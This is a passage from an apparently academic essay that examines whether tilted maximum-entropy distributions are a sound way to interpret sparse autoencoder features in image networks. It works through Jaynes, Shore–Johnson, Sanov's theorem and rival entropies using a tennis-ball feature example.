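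Someone interpreting a feature has no archive, but they have the network and can compute s(x) for any image. They picked the mean activation of 5.2 themselves rather than learning that some set of images has it, and they know that the mean for ordinary images is 0.52. Picking 5.2 doesn't make them expect more tennis balls in the next batch of photographs. In Doyle's game, they would have no opponent and no real distribution to guess.

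The interpreter doesn't know everything about the feature, because nobody has run the network on every possible image and the feature may respond to things that nobody has tried. This is uncertainty about the function s, which the interpreter can reduce by computing more activations. The tilted distribution takes s as given, so its spread doesn't represent that uncertainty.

Caticha defines information as whatever constrains rational belief, and allows it to be false as long as we accept it as true. The chosen average doesn't meet this condition, because the interpreter never accepts that ordinary images have a mean activation of 5.2, so the definition doesn't support the updating interpretation. Caticha also says that a rational person must use judgment before accepting a constraint as a basis for changing their beliefs.

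Jaynes required even more background knowledge. Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, argue that Jaynes never meant the method for updating an existing distribution. On their reading, we choose a distribution by maximum entropy and then update it by Bayesian conditioning as events occur. If the evidence shows that we left out a constraint, we discard the distribution and start again. They quote Jaynes as saying that a statement about a mean can serve as a constraint but can't be conditioned on with Bayes' theorem, because it doesn't report an event.

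The constraints also have to describe the process that produces the outcomes. In *Where Do We Stand on Maximum Entropy?* (1978), Jaynes defends his die example by appealing to how people make dice. Hollowing out the spots removes one more spot of ivory from the four than from the three opposite it, three more from the five than from the two, and five more from the six than from the one. This shifts the center of gravity and should make the probabilities change steadily with the number of spots. The average roll is a sensible thing to constrain because it tracks this physical cause. Gaifman and Vasudevan conclude that the user must know enough about the situation to justify the choice of constraint before applying the method.

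The activation score is relevant to a feature but doesn't play this role. Photographers don't take pictures in proportion to exp( β s(x) ). Zhou and colleagues' generator does push images toward higher activation, but they designed it to approximate the tilted distribution, so its behavior can't justify choosing that distribution.

### Good: a hypothesis to test

The statistician I. J. Good made a more modest claim in his 1963 paper *Maximum Entropy for Hypothesis Formulation*. He treated the maximum entropy distribution as a way to generate a null hypothesis, which researchers then test against data without having to believe it beforehand.

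Good mainly applied maximum entropy to tables of counts. Suppose 40 of 100 photographs were taken outdoors and 30 show a dog. If we know only these totals, maximizing entropy makes the two properties independent, which predicts 12 outdoor photographs with dogs. If we then count 25, we have evidence that dogs and outdoor settings are associated. The prediction was wrong but still useful, because it gave us a number to compare with the count.

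This seems close to how researchers use images of features. They look at the images, propose "tennis balls", and check whether the proposal predicts activations on new images. But the hypothesis they are testing is the phrase "tennis balls", and the tilted distribution only helped someone think of it. Top images, optimized images or a lucky guess could also have suggested the phrase, and researchers would test it the same way. So on Good's reading, researchers can use the tilted distribution, but it has no special status.

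No count of images can refute the tilted distribution either, because the smallest-shift definition makes it the feature's meaning. In Good's example, by contrast, the photographs contain an actual number of outdoor dogs, so an estimate of that number can be wrong. We could test whether the tilted distribution helps people predict activations better than other distributions do, which would test its usefulness as an explanation. Zhou and colleagues need that kind of evidence, but it comes from experiments with people, not from Good's argument.

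### Supposing that the feature is active

The best reply to the objection that nobody has learned an average is that the average can be hypothetical. We can ask what images would be like if they activated a feature at 5.2 on average, just as an engineer can ask how a bridge would behave under twice its usual load without believing that the load has doubled. This fits Zhou and colleagues' stated aim of characterizing how a feature "reshapes the natural image distribution".

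Skyrms (1987), in *Updating, supposing, and maxent*, argues that much of the controversy over maximum entropy may come from confusing updating beliefs with supposing, which takes us from one set of chances to another. Skyrms finds maximum entropy reasonable as a rule for supposing but inadequate as a rule for updating by the standards of dynamic coherence, which concern how a person's beliefs at different times should fit together.

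A small example shows a problem with updating beliefs by minimizing KL divergence. Take three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2 points. If we learn that the average is 1.5, the rule lowers the probability of the middle outcome from 0.33 to 0.27. If we learn that the average is 0.5, the probability also falls to 0.27. It falls for every average except 1, which leaves it unchanged. Someone who plans to follow the rule therefore knows in advance that their probability for the middle outcome cannot go up and will probably go down, yet they keep it at 0.33 until they learn the average. Gaifman and Vasudevan call such a method "deceptive" and argue that this makes it incoherent as a way of updating beliefs.

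The same behavior is harmless when we are only supposing. We can suppose an average of 0.5 and then an average of 1.5 without expecting to believe either, so the resulting probabilities don't have to average out to our present ones. People also seem to treat supposing and learning differently. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and Tentori, 2012) reports three experiments in which supposing one event changed people's judgments of another less than learning that the event was true. This supports the distinction, though it doesn't show that people minimize KL divergence when they suppose something.

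Skyrms's endorsement requires the distributions that meet the constraint to form a closed, convex set. A set is convex if any mixture of two distributions in it is also in it. The mean constraint meets this condition, because mixing two distributions with means of at least 5.2 gives another with a mean of at least 5.2. The threshold constraint also meets it. In both cases, the rule selects a single closest distribution, much as some theories of "if" statements select the closest situation in which the "if" clause is true.

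Some rule of least change is plausible for supposition, because when we suppose one thing we usually hold other things fixed. It is less clear that KL divergence measures the relevant change. Chances belong to processes, and how a process would change depends on what changes it. Here are two ways the mean activation of ordinary images might rise to 5.2, with the tilted distribution for comparison.

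| What changes | Tennis ball on a court | Empty court | Everything else | KL divergence from p, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis coverage crowds out everything else | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 2.30 |
| People take more photographs of tennis balls | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 1.29 |
| Tilting | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 1.21 |

What would happen if the average rose depends on which of these changes is more likely, and the tilted distribution corresponds to neither. A defender of the smallest-shift definition can reply that the supposition concerns only activation, so we shouldn't add a story about photographers. That is reasonable, but it relies on Jaynes's idea that we should add nothing beyond the constraint. We would then need a reason for measuring additions by KL divergence that doesn't depend on ignorance of a real distribution.

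Supposition also leaves the target m open. Evidence set the average for Jaynes's die, but one supposed average is as legitimate as another, and Skyrms's rule applies only after we have chosen one. In their main experiments on DINOv3, Zhou and colleagues tuned each method to an activation level close to that of the top four ImageNet images, so that they could compare the methods on equal terms. This would be a poor general rule for choosing m. In the tennis example, the top images all show tennis balls, so m would be 10. Only one distribution reaches that mean, and it contains nothing but tennis balls, so we would get the same answer as we did from the top images.

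The average among active images, 5.2 in the example, is a less extreme target. In a real network, however, it depends on the cutoff between active and inactive, and one reason for using the mean constraint was to avoid choosing a cutoff. We could instead show people images for a range of targets, so that they see courts and balls at low activation and mostly balls at high activation. That would probably be more informative, but the feature's meaning would then be a family of distributions rather than the single one that the smallest-shift definition was supposed to give.

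## Consistency axioms and the statistics of large samples

Kullback's and Jaynes's reasons for minimizing KL divergence depend on ideas about evidence and ignorance that an interpreter of features may not accept. Two other arguments, both more formal, avoid those ideas. One assumes only that a method of inference should never give contradictory results, and the other comes from the mathematics of random sampling.

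### Shore and Johnson's axioms

In *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Shore and Johnson (1978; journal version 1980) considered someone who has a prior distribution p and learns something about an unknown true distribution, such as its mean. They assumed that a method of inference combines p with the new information by choosing the distribution q that minimizes some function of q and p. They then asked which functions give the same answer when the same information can be processed in several ways.

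Their uniqueness axiom requires one answer for each prior and each piece of information. Minimizing total variation violates it because it can allow more than one answer. Suppose again that four in five tennis balls are yellow and the rest are orange. The smallest change in total variation that gives a mean of 5.2 moves 0.468 of the probability from "everything else" to tennis balls, but the total variation is the same however we divide that 0.468 between yellow and orange.

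The invariance axiom requires that the answer not depend on how we describe the outcomes. For example, one camera might store the brightness of each pixel and another its logarithm. We should get the same distribution over photographs whether we convert the files before or after applying the method.

Subset independence concerns information about one part of the possibilities. Suppose we learn that half of all images now show tennis, and that balls and empty courts are equally common among them. We have learned nothing about the mix within the other half, so the ratio of portraits to landscapes in it must stay the same.

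System independence applies to separate systems, such as two photographs from unrelated sources. Suppose each photograph has a prior probability of 0.5 of showing a dog, and we then learn that the true probability is 0.75 for each source. Treating the photographs separately gives 0.75 for each. If we treat them as a pair, Shore and Johnson require us to multiply the separate probabilities, which gives a probability of 0.5625 that both show dogs and 0.0625 that neither does.

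They proved that only KL(q||p), or a function with the same minimum, satisfies all four axioms. Subset independence and invariance reduce the candidates to sums in which image x contributes q(x) × h(q(x)/p(x)) for some function h. System independence then determines h. For a pair of independent systems, the ratio q/p is the product of the two separate ratios, while the effects of the two constraints add, so h must be the logarithm, which turns products into sums.

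This proof relies heavily on changes of coordinates, but on a finite list such as our three kinds of image, the only possible change is to swap labels. On such a list, the sum of q(x) × log( q(x)/p(x)² ) also satisfies the four axioms. Someone who minimized it without having learned anything would still lower the probability of a tennis ball from 0.02 to 0.0005. In 1983, Johnson and Shore published a correction that adds an axiom for the discrete case, requiring the answer to be p if there is no new information.

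Shore and Johnson's theorem applies to information in the form of expected values or bounds on them, which includes both the mean constraint and the threshold constraint. It therefore supports tilting when we have learned a mean and conditioning when we have learned that the feature is active. It does not determine which of the two constraints to use.

They also assume that a true distribution exists and that the constraint is a fact about it. As with Jaynes's argument, this doesn't describe an interpreter who picks a target mean. Some of the axioms are still reasonable demands on an explanation. For example, what a feature means shouldn't depend on whether a file stores brightness or its logarithm. System independence, the axiom critics have disputed most, is harder to carry over.

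### The disputed axiom and its rivals

Karbelkar (1986), and later Uffink (1997) in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, objected that Shore and Johnson's formal version of system independence is stronger than their informal one. Informally, treating independent systems separately or together should give the same result, but the formal axiom requires the joint answer to be a product even if we haven't been told that the systems are independent. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, state the objection as a distinction between having no information about an interaction and knowing that there are no correlations.

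If we do know that the systems are independent, we can make that a further condition and search only among products. A whole family of divergences then gives consistent answers:

D(q||p) = [ the sum over all images x of q(x) × ( q(x)/p(x) )^η − 1 ] / [ η(η + 1) ].

For a product distribution, this sum is the product of two separate sums, so we can optimize one system at a time. The formula is undefined at η = 0 and η = −1, but its limits there are KL(q||p) and the reversed divergence, KL(p||q). For updating probabilities, the family is equivalent to the Rényi and Tsallis entropies.

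The choice of η greatly affects the tennis example. Each row below has a mean activation of 5.2 and the smallest possible divergence from p for its value of η.

| η | Tennis ball on a court | Empty court | Everything else | Balls per empty court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.315 | 0.513 | 0.172 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.273 | 1.1 |
| 0, which is KL(q‖p) | 0.453 | 0.166 | 0.380 | 2.7 |
| −1, which is KL(p‖q) | 0.494 | 0.065 | 0.441 | 7.7 |

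Someone who saw images from the top row would probably call this a tennis court feature. If they saw images from the bottom row instead, they would call it a tennis ball feature and might never notice the empty courts. All four rows use the same network, reference distribution and target.

Jizba and Korbel restrict the family to values of η above −1. They exclude Burg entropy, which corresponds to KL(p||q) when the prior probabilities are equal, because they say it doesn't lead to equal probabilities in the absence of information. This seems to be a mistake, since Burg entropy is the sum of log q(x), which is largest when all the probabilities are equal. The exclusion would matter little even if it were correct, because values of η just above −1 give almost the same distribution as −1.

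In the dog photograph example, setting η = 1 without the axiom's independence condition gives probabilities of 0.50 for a dog in both photographs, 0.25 for a dog only in the first, 0.25 for a dog only in the second, and 0 for no dog in either. We would conclude that at least one photograph must show a dog, although nobody told us the photographs were linked. Defenders of KL divergence regard this as an unwarranted assumption. Their critics reply that multiplying the probabilities also assumes something about how the photographs are related.

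Caticha and Giffin's *Updating Probabilities* (2006; not Grünwald and Halpern's paper of the same name) accepts the weaker axiom and tries to recover KL divergence from it. They first prove that the axiom excludes everything outside the η family. They then argue that η must belong to the system under study, not the person making the inference, because people with the same prior and the same information should agree. Suppose one system is on Earth and another is in a distant galaxy. A joint inference uses a single η, and it agrees with the separate inferences only if both systems have that value. Any other system on Earth that is independent of the distant one must also have that value, so they conclude that η is a universal constant.

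Caticha and Giffin use physics to find the constant. Statistical mechanics uses η = 0, and they call its success for systems at or near thermal equilibrium "an experimental fact without any known exceptions". Their argument therefore has an empirical premise, and it also assumes that a single rule works for every system.

Jizba and Korbel reject that second assumption for strongly correlated systems. In one of their examples, we know only one average, b, for a pair of quantum systems. When b is between about 0.41 and 0.5, maximizing ordinary entropy leads us to infer that the pair is entangled, meaning correlated in a specifically quantum way, even though an unentangled state fits the same average. Using η of 1 or more avoids this false inference.

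The dispute continues. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (Korbel, 2026) reviews an exchange in which Pressé and colleagues argued that the rival entropies introduce biases the data don't justify, while Tsallis questioned whether their reading of the axioms suits strongly correlated systems. Korbel thinks that requiring a product adds information, so we shouldn't require one when we know only about the separate systems. *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026) likewise treats the whole family as admissible. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (Somazzi and Garlaschelli, 2023) proposes a further axiom that would let researchers estimate the parameter from data.

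None of this determines η for a neural feature. The success of thermodynamics is evidence about physical systems, not about which images help people understand a network. Estimating η requires data from the distribution we are trying to infer, and an interpreter who has only chosen a target mean has no such data.

The disputed axiom also matters little when interpreting one feature at a time. All the divergences in the table keep images with the same activation in their ordinary proportions, so none of them would introduce a false link between the feature and, say, the time of day. In the dog example, the divergences gave different results about independence because we had constrained two systems at once.

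Tilting has a related advantage when a single score sums contributions from independent parts of an image, as an average over regions might. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the parts remain independent under the tilted distribution. The other divergences would generally introduce correlations that a viewer could mistake for something the feature responds to. This is a reason to prefer KL divergence for such features, although it comes from what we want an explanation to show and not from the consistency of inference.

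The game Doyle described also depends on the logarithm, because the tilted distribution has the best worst case when payments are logarithmic. Grünwald and Dawid extended this idea in 2004 to a broad class of scoring rules, each with its own entropy and measure of divergence. If we instead score forecasts by squared error and judge ours by how much it improves on p, the forecast with the best worst case at a mean of 5.2 has 51% tennis balls, 2% empty courts and 47% other images. The worst-case argument therefore supports tilting only for someone with a reason to use logarithmic scores.

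### Why large samples favor the tilted distribution

Random sampling gives a firmer reason to use KL(q||p), and a small calculation shows where it comes from. Draw ten images independently from p and suppose that they happen to have a mean activation of exactly 5.2. This occurs about once in four million batches. The activations must add up to 52, and only two combinations achieve this:

| Tennis balls | Empty courts | Everything else | Possible orders | Probability |
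|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4,200 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 45 | 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The combination with two balls and eight courts has exactly the proportions we get by conditioning on the feature being active. The other combination is about 8,300 times as likely, because it can occur in 93 times as many orders and each order is 89 times as probable, since it includes three images of the common kind. If we know only that a batch averages 5.2, we should expect it to contain images that have nothing to do with tennis.

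When all outcomes are equally likely, the probability of a set of numbers depends only on how many orders it can appear in. Korbel gives the example of five dice with an average of 3.8. The numbers 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1 can appear in 120 orders, while four fours and a three can appear in only 5, so the first set is 24 times as likely. The imbalance grows exponentially with the number of dice.

Jaynes's concentration theorem shows that most long sequences satisfying a constraint have frequencies with nearly maximal entropy. For example, if 1,000 rolls of a die average 4.5, about 95% of the possible sequences with that average have frequencies whose entropy is between 1.609 nats and the maximum of 1.614. If all these sequences are equally likely, someone who guesses the maximum entropy distribution will nearly always be close to the actual frequencies.

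Sanov's theorem covers outcomes with unequal probabilities. For any suitable set of distributions, such as those with a mean of at least 5.2, the probability that the frequencies in n independent draws fall in the set shrinks roughly as exp(−nD), where D is the smallest KL(q||p) in the set. For a mean of at least 5.2, D is 1.21 nats, so each extra image makes the event about 3.4 times less likely. For a sample made up entirely of tennis images, D is 2.30 nats, and each extra image makes the event ten times less likely.

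The theorem involves a minimum because when an unlikely event happens, it nearly always happens in the least unlikely way. A large sample could reach a mean of 5.2 with many different mixtures of images, but mixtures far from the tilted one are exponentially rarer. *A Comment on the Tsallis Maximum Entropy Principle* makes the same point in physics. The frequencies in a large sample with a given mean approach the distribution that maximizes ordinary entropy, not one of the Tsallis alternatives. So we don't need an axiom to choose η when the draws are independent.

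Sanov's theorem gives a rate for large n, and small samples can differ from it considerably. *Sharp finite-sample concentration of independent variables* (2020) proves that for convex sets, such as the one here, exp(−nD) is an upper bound at every sample size, and gives a correction that tightens it. For ten images, the uncorrected bound on the probability of a mean of at least 5.2 is about 1 in 180,000, and the actual probability is about 1 in 1.9 million.

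### A random member of an unusual batch

The conditional limit theorem, which Van Campenhout and Cover proved in 1981, describes individual members of a large batch of independent draws from p. If the batch has a mean score of m, a randomly chosen member approximately follows the tilted distribution with mean m, and the approximation becomes exact as the batch grows. *Asymptotic Behavior of a Sequence of Conditional Probability Distributions* (2019) describes this as a case of the Gibbs conditioning principle.

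The table shows the convergence in the tennis example. It gives the probabilities for one randomly chosen member of a batch that averages exactly 5.2.

| Images in the batch | Tennis ball on a court | Empty court | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 20 | 0.458 | 0.154 | 0.388 |
| 100 | 0.453 | 0.167 | 0.380 |
| Limit (the tilted distribution) | 0.453 | 0.166 | 0.380 |

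At 100 images, the difference is already too small for a viewer to notice. Csiszar generalized the theorem in 1984 to other convex sets of distributions. That work also implies that the images in a batch are asymptotically "quasi independent", the term used in *The Information Projection in Moment Inequality Models* (2021). This means that a few images from a very large batch behave almost like separate draws from the tilted distribution. *Gibbs principle with infinitely many constraints* (2024) extends results of this kind to infinitely many constraints.

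The draws have to be independent. Suppose photographs arrive in albums, and each album is either all tennis or has no tennis at all. A batch with a high average would then most likely include a few tennis albums, with balls and empty courts in the proportions usual for such albums. Korbel discusses physical systems in which interactions or dependence on history similarly change the counting, and other entropies replace the usual one.

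The theorem also depends on what we know about the batch. We might want to predict three things, all starting from the same p.

| What we know | What we predict | Tennis ball on a court | Empty court | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One randomly drawn image activates the feature | That image | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| A large random batch averages 5.2 | A random member of the batch | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
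| A large random batch averages 5.2, and p is certainly correct | The next image after the batch | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

In the top row, we have learned that an event occurred, and Bayesian conditioning gives the answer. The same is true if we learn that every image in a batch activates the feature. Each image then has a 0.80 probability of being an empty court, and a large batch will have a mean close to 5.2. Two batches can therefore have the same average but very different contents if we know that every image is active in one and know only the average of the other.

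The bottom row follows from independence. If we are sure that photographs come from p, an unusual batch is a coincidence and doesn't change our prediction for the next photograph. Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, models the case where we are less sure, using a number L for our confidence in p and N for the number of photographs in the batch. When L is much larger than N, the observed average has almost no effect, and the next photograph still follows p. When N is much larger than L, the next photograph follows the tilted distribution.

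This brings tilting closer to ordinary prediction, but it requires a particular view of how p might be wrong. Porta Mana assumes that the probability of alternative long-run frequencies falls roughly as exp(−L × KL), where KL is their divergence from p. Someone who thought that errors in p usually came from too much sports coverage would start with different probabilities and reach a different prediction. Both starting points are consistent with the laws of probability, so using KL divergence here is an assumption about the world.

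Suppose a large batch of independently drawn ordinary images happens to have a mean activation of m, and we know nothing else about it. The tilted distribution still describes what a randomly chosen image from that batch would show, and the description becomes exact in the limit of large batches. The 38% of images without any tennis belong in this distribution, because a minority of strongly activating images would bring the batch to that mean and the rest would be common ones.

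An interpreter usually wants to know what an image contains when the feature responds to it, and can find out by conditioning on that response.

Even someone who came across such a batch would probably not attribute it to chance. If 100 photographs uploaded to a website averaged 5.2, a tennis tournament would be a much better explanation, since fewer than one in 10⁵² batches of ordinary images have that average. To predict what the photographs showed, we would need to know what people photograph at tournaments.

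## How the form of the activation constraint changes the answer

Before we can condition on a feature's response or tilt toward it, we have to express "the feature is active" as a mathematical constraint. The arguments of Kullback, Jaynes, and Shore and Johnson concern how to choose among the distributions that satisfy a constraint, and they don't help us choose the constraint itself.

Here are six requirements that someone might reasonably set for the tennis feature, each with the smallest shift that meets it.

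| Requirement | Tennis ball on a court | Empty court | Everything else | KL divergence from p, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every image has an activation above 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 3.91 |
| Every image has an activation above 0, and the average is at least 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.53 |
| Every image has an activation above 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 2.30 |
| The average activation is at least 5.2 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 1.21 |
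| The average square root of the activation is at least 1.59 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| At least 62% of images have an activation above 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

The share of tennis balls ranges from 12% to 100%, although the feature, the reference distribution and the divergence are the same in every row.

If we put no limits on the requirement, we can make almost any distribution the smallest shift. For any q with a finite divergence from p, we can define a new score g(x) = log( q(x)/p(x) ) and require the average of g to be at least as high as it is under q. Tilting p by g with β = 1 then gives back q, so MDI excludes none of these distributions until we restrict the constraints. If we allow only averages of increasing functions of the activation, images with the same activation keep the relative proportions they have under p, and the ratio q/p never falls as activation rises.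 All six rows of the table satisfy both restrictions.

### Constraint rules

Statisticians face a similar gap between what they know and the constraint they impose. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, observes that people usually state the principle for constraints on probabilities, but in practice they have data, so they need a "constraint rule" to turn the data into a constraint. The usual rule sets the expected value equal to the observed average. For example, if 1,000 rolls of a die average 4.5, the new distribution must have a mean of 4.5.

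Setting an expected value equal to the observed average is an extra assumption. *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*, a LessWrong discussion, gives Laplace's rule of succession as a counterexample. Laplace's rule estimates the probability of success on the next trial as (successes + 1)/(trials + 2). After 8 successes in 10 trials, the observed average is 0.80, but the estimate is 9/12, or 0.75. Uffink argues that Jaynes's justification of the assumption is unsatisfactory, and that other rules for setting the constraint can lead to very different probabilities.

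With a die, the usual rule is approximately right after many rolls, because their average tends to be close to the expected value. Someone interpreting a feature chooses the requirement without such data, so Uffink's point applies more strongly to them than to Jaynes.

### The Friedman–Shimony objection

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued in 1971 that Jaynes's method conflicts with the ordinary rules for learning from evidence. Friedman's *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes* (1973) restates the argument for a physical system when we know only its possible energies. The method gives every possible energy the same probability. If we then learn the expected energy, the method gives probabilities that rise or fall exponentially with energy. The two answers are consistent only if we were certain beforehand that the expected energy would equal the plain average of the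 possible energies.

*Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (Shimony, 1973) proves this for any quantity with at least three distinct values, and the proof carries over to the tennis example. Suppose we are about to learn the true average activation of ordinary images, and we plan to tilt p to match it. Until we learn the average, we don't know β. Our present probability for each kind of image should equal the average of the probabilities we might end up with, weighted by how likely we think each one is.

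Tilting multiplies an image's probability by exp(β s(x))/Z. The average of this factor over the possible values of β must therefore equal 1 at activations of 0, 4 and 10. For any β other than zero, exp(βs) curves upward as s increases, so the averaged factor does too, and such a curve can't have the same height at three different points. The condition can hold only if we are certain that β is zero, which means being certain that the average activation is 0.52 before anyone tells us.

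Shimony used a die to show why this kind of certainty is unreasonable. A die whose center of mass lies closer to one face tends to land with the opposite face up. To be certain that the average roll is 3.5, we would have to give zero probability to nearly every possible position of the center of mass. Jaynes's approach is supposed to represent ignorance, so it shouldn't rule out loaded dice in advance.

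Jaynes's defenders disagreed about what had gone wrong. In *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, Tribus and Motroni (1972) argued that there was no inconsistency. They held that "the expected value is the middle one" and "I have no reason to prefer any value" lead to the same distribution because they mean the same thing. Friedman replied that this assumes the method under dispute. Someone who has measured an average knows more than someone who has measured nothing.

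Arthur Hobson accepted and defended the certainty. He argued that if the background data don't link one trial to another, the prediction is correct relative to those data, even if it turns out to be wrong because the data were incomplete. Shimony answered that using the same die for every roll already links the rolls. The data's failure to mention a link is no reason to give it zero probability.

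A Bayesian can avoid the problem by starting with probabilities over the possible distributions. In the earlier example with three outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2 points, suppose every set of three probabilities is equally plausible. The middle outcome then starts with a probability of 0.33. Learning that the expected value is exactly 1 raises this probability to 0.50, while learning instead that the expected value is 1.5 lowers it to 0.25. Maximizing entropy gave 0.33 and 0.27 in these cases. Frieden reports in *Dice, entropy, and likelihood* (1985) that Bayesian solutions to Jaynes's die problem also "depart radically" from the maximum entropy one.

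Williamson (2009), in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, accepts that there is a conflict but attributes it to conditioning. On this view, people should work out their degrees of belief afresh from all their evidence and needn't preserve earlier ones. Williamson says the two methods agree when the new evidence is an event in the original set of possibilities, it imposes no constraint except that the event has probability 1, and the conditioned distribution still satisfies any earlier constraints. "This image activates the feature" can meet these conditions, but "the average activation is 5.2" can't because it isn't an event in the space of single images, as Jaynes insisted.

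Uffink considers the constraint rule crucial to this debate. We can condition on "1,000 rolls averaged 4.5" if we treat it as an event in the space of long sequences of rolls, but the usual constraint rule replaces that event with a claim about the expected value of one roll. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) argues that a general method must handle both constraints on averages and direct observations of samples.

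The Friedman–Shimony objection concerns learning, so it doesn't apply to someone who stipulates an average activation. Neither does Friedman's further objection that no finite amount of evidence can fix an expected value exactly. But stipulating the average means giving up the evidence that would have favored one constraint over another.

### Silent images

A mean constraint lets strongly activating images offset images that don't activate the feature at all. At a mean activation of 5.2, images that don't activate the tennis feature make up 38% of the tilted distribution.

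The reason is easiest to see for a feature with only two possible activations, 0 and a. Its mean activation is a times the share of active images, so a target of m requires that share to be m/a. All active images have the same activation, so tilting multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves their proportions unchanged. The tilted distribution is therefore the conditioned distribution mixed with inactive images.

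For example, suppose the tennis feature had an activation of 10 on both balls and empty courts. At a mean of 5.2, 52% of the images would activate the feature, with tennis balls making up 10% and empty courts 42%, in their usual ratio of one to four. The share of inactive images, 48%, would depend only on the target we had picked, so we couldn't learn anything from it about what activates the feature. Shimony's proof also doesn't apply to a feature with two activation levels, because it needs three.

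When a feature has several levels of activation, silent images also affect the mix of active ones. If tennis were ten times rarer, with balls making up 0.2% of ordinary images and empty courts 0.8%, the network would respond to each image as before. But with more silent images, β would have to rise from 0.40 to 0.63 to reach a mean activation of 5.2, and a larger β gives more weight to stronger activations. The table compares the results.

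| | Tennis ball on a court | Empty court | Everything else | Balls per empty court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting, original frequencies | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 2.7 |
| Tilting, tennis ten times rarer | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 11 |
| Conditioning on "active", either case | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.25 |

People who saw the second mixture would learn much less about empty courts, only because there are more photographs of other things.

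A mean constraint therefore doesn't guarantee that the distribution concentrates on strongly activating images, which Zhou and colleagues call faithfulness. We could fix this by allowing only active images and then tilting the distribution within them, as in the second row of the first table. But that brings back a cutoff, which the mean constraint was meant to avoid.

Zero is a natural cutoff for SAEs because they set most activations to exactly zero, but which activations they set to zero depends on the SAE's design. Zhou and colleagues trained a variant called a transcoder, which keeps the 64 largest activations at each position in the image and sets the rest to zero. A feature can therefore be inactive at a position because 64 others had larger activations there, even if it would have been active with a limit of 128.

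### Rescaling the activation

A threshold constraint uses only the order of the activations. If we replace every activation and the cutoff with their square roots, the same images pass. A mean constraint also depends on the spacing between activations, so taking square roots changes the answer.

To compare several scales fairly, we can adjust β so that the silent share is always 38%.

| Score | Ball's score | Empty court's score | Share of balls | Share of empty courts |
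|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if active, 0 if not | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Square root of the activation | 3.16 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Activation | 10 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Square of the activation | 100 | 16 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

All four scores are zero on the same images, and the last three rank all images identically. Yet empty courts slightly outnumber balls in the second row, while balls outnumber empty courts about eight to one in the last. By choosing other increasing scales, we could get any share of balls between 12% and 62%. The shares still depend on the scale if we match the scales in a different way. For example, if we tilt by the square root until the original activation averages 5.2, we get about 39% balls, 34% empty courts and 28% other images.

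Shore and Johnson's invariance axiom covers changes in how we describe the images. Replacing s with its square root changes the constraint instead, so the axiom doesn't rule out a different answer.

The mean constraint therefore needs a privileged scale, and an SAE provides a plausible one. In the decoder's sum, an activation of 10 contributes two and a half times as much as an activation of 4, and taking the square root of the activations would not preserve this ratio. The choice of unit doesn't matter, because if we double every activation and the target, β halves and the distribution stays the same.

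But a linear contribution to the reconstruction doesn't imply a linear effect on the rest of the network, since later layers aren't linear. The SAE's training also gives some support to using the square of the activation instead, because it penalizes squared error. If a feature's direction is at right angles to the others and the reconstruction is otherwise perfect, leaving the feature out adds an error proportional to its squared activation. By that standard, a ball matters 6.25 times as much as an empty court.

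Even if the linear scale is the right measure of a feature's contribution, we would still need a reason to average that contribution over images. A mean constraint treats activations of 10 and 0 on two images as equivalent to activations of 5 on both. That makes sense for a quantity whose total matters, such as energy. But the decoder only adds up the contributions of different features to the same image, and never adds activations across images.

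### One score for many positions

The score s(x) summarizes a feature's activations at 256 positions, and the linear argument covers only part of it. The average over positions reflects the feature's total contribution to the reconstruction, apart from the treatment of negative values, but Zhou and colleagues also give a weight of 0.3 to the maximum, which doesn't reflect that total.

At this weight, the photograph of a small object and the photograph of a texture from the opening section score nearly the same, 6.05 and 6. At β = 0.5, raising the weight on the maximum to 0.5 makes tilting favor the object by a factor of 7.5, while lowering it to 0.1 makes tilting favor the texture by a factor of 7.1.

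The choice of summary also affects how often an object appears within an image. Under the maximum alone, an image scores 20 whether the feature responds strongly at one position or equally strongly at all 256. Under the mixture, the image with one strong position scores 6.05, while the image with the repeated pattern still scores 20. At β = 0.5, tilting then multiplies the probability of the repeated pattern by about 1,070 relative to the single object. Repeated patterns may be rare enough among ordinary images to offset this, but people who saw one in the results couldn't tell whether it appeared because the feature responds to repetition or because the average gives repeated patterns a higher score.

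We could avoid the summary by describing what surrounds a single position when the feature is active there. This would give a distribution over positions in images, so an image with many active positions would count many times. We would still have to decide whether that is the right way to count.

### Activation levels and the target mean

Zhou and colleagues describe a real feature that resembles the invented one. They generated images with EnergyDPS, their diffusion-based method for sampling approximately from the tilted distribution, and arranged them by activation score. At low scores, the images show green, court-like surfaces and line markings, with a faint ball or none. At high scores, they consistently contain a prominent tennis ball, while the surroundings vary more. Zhou and colleagues base their warning against relying on extreme activations on this example.

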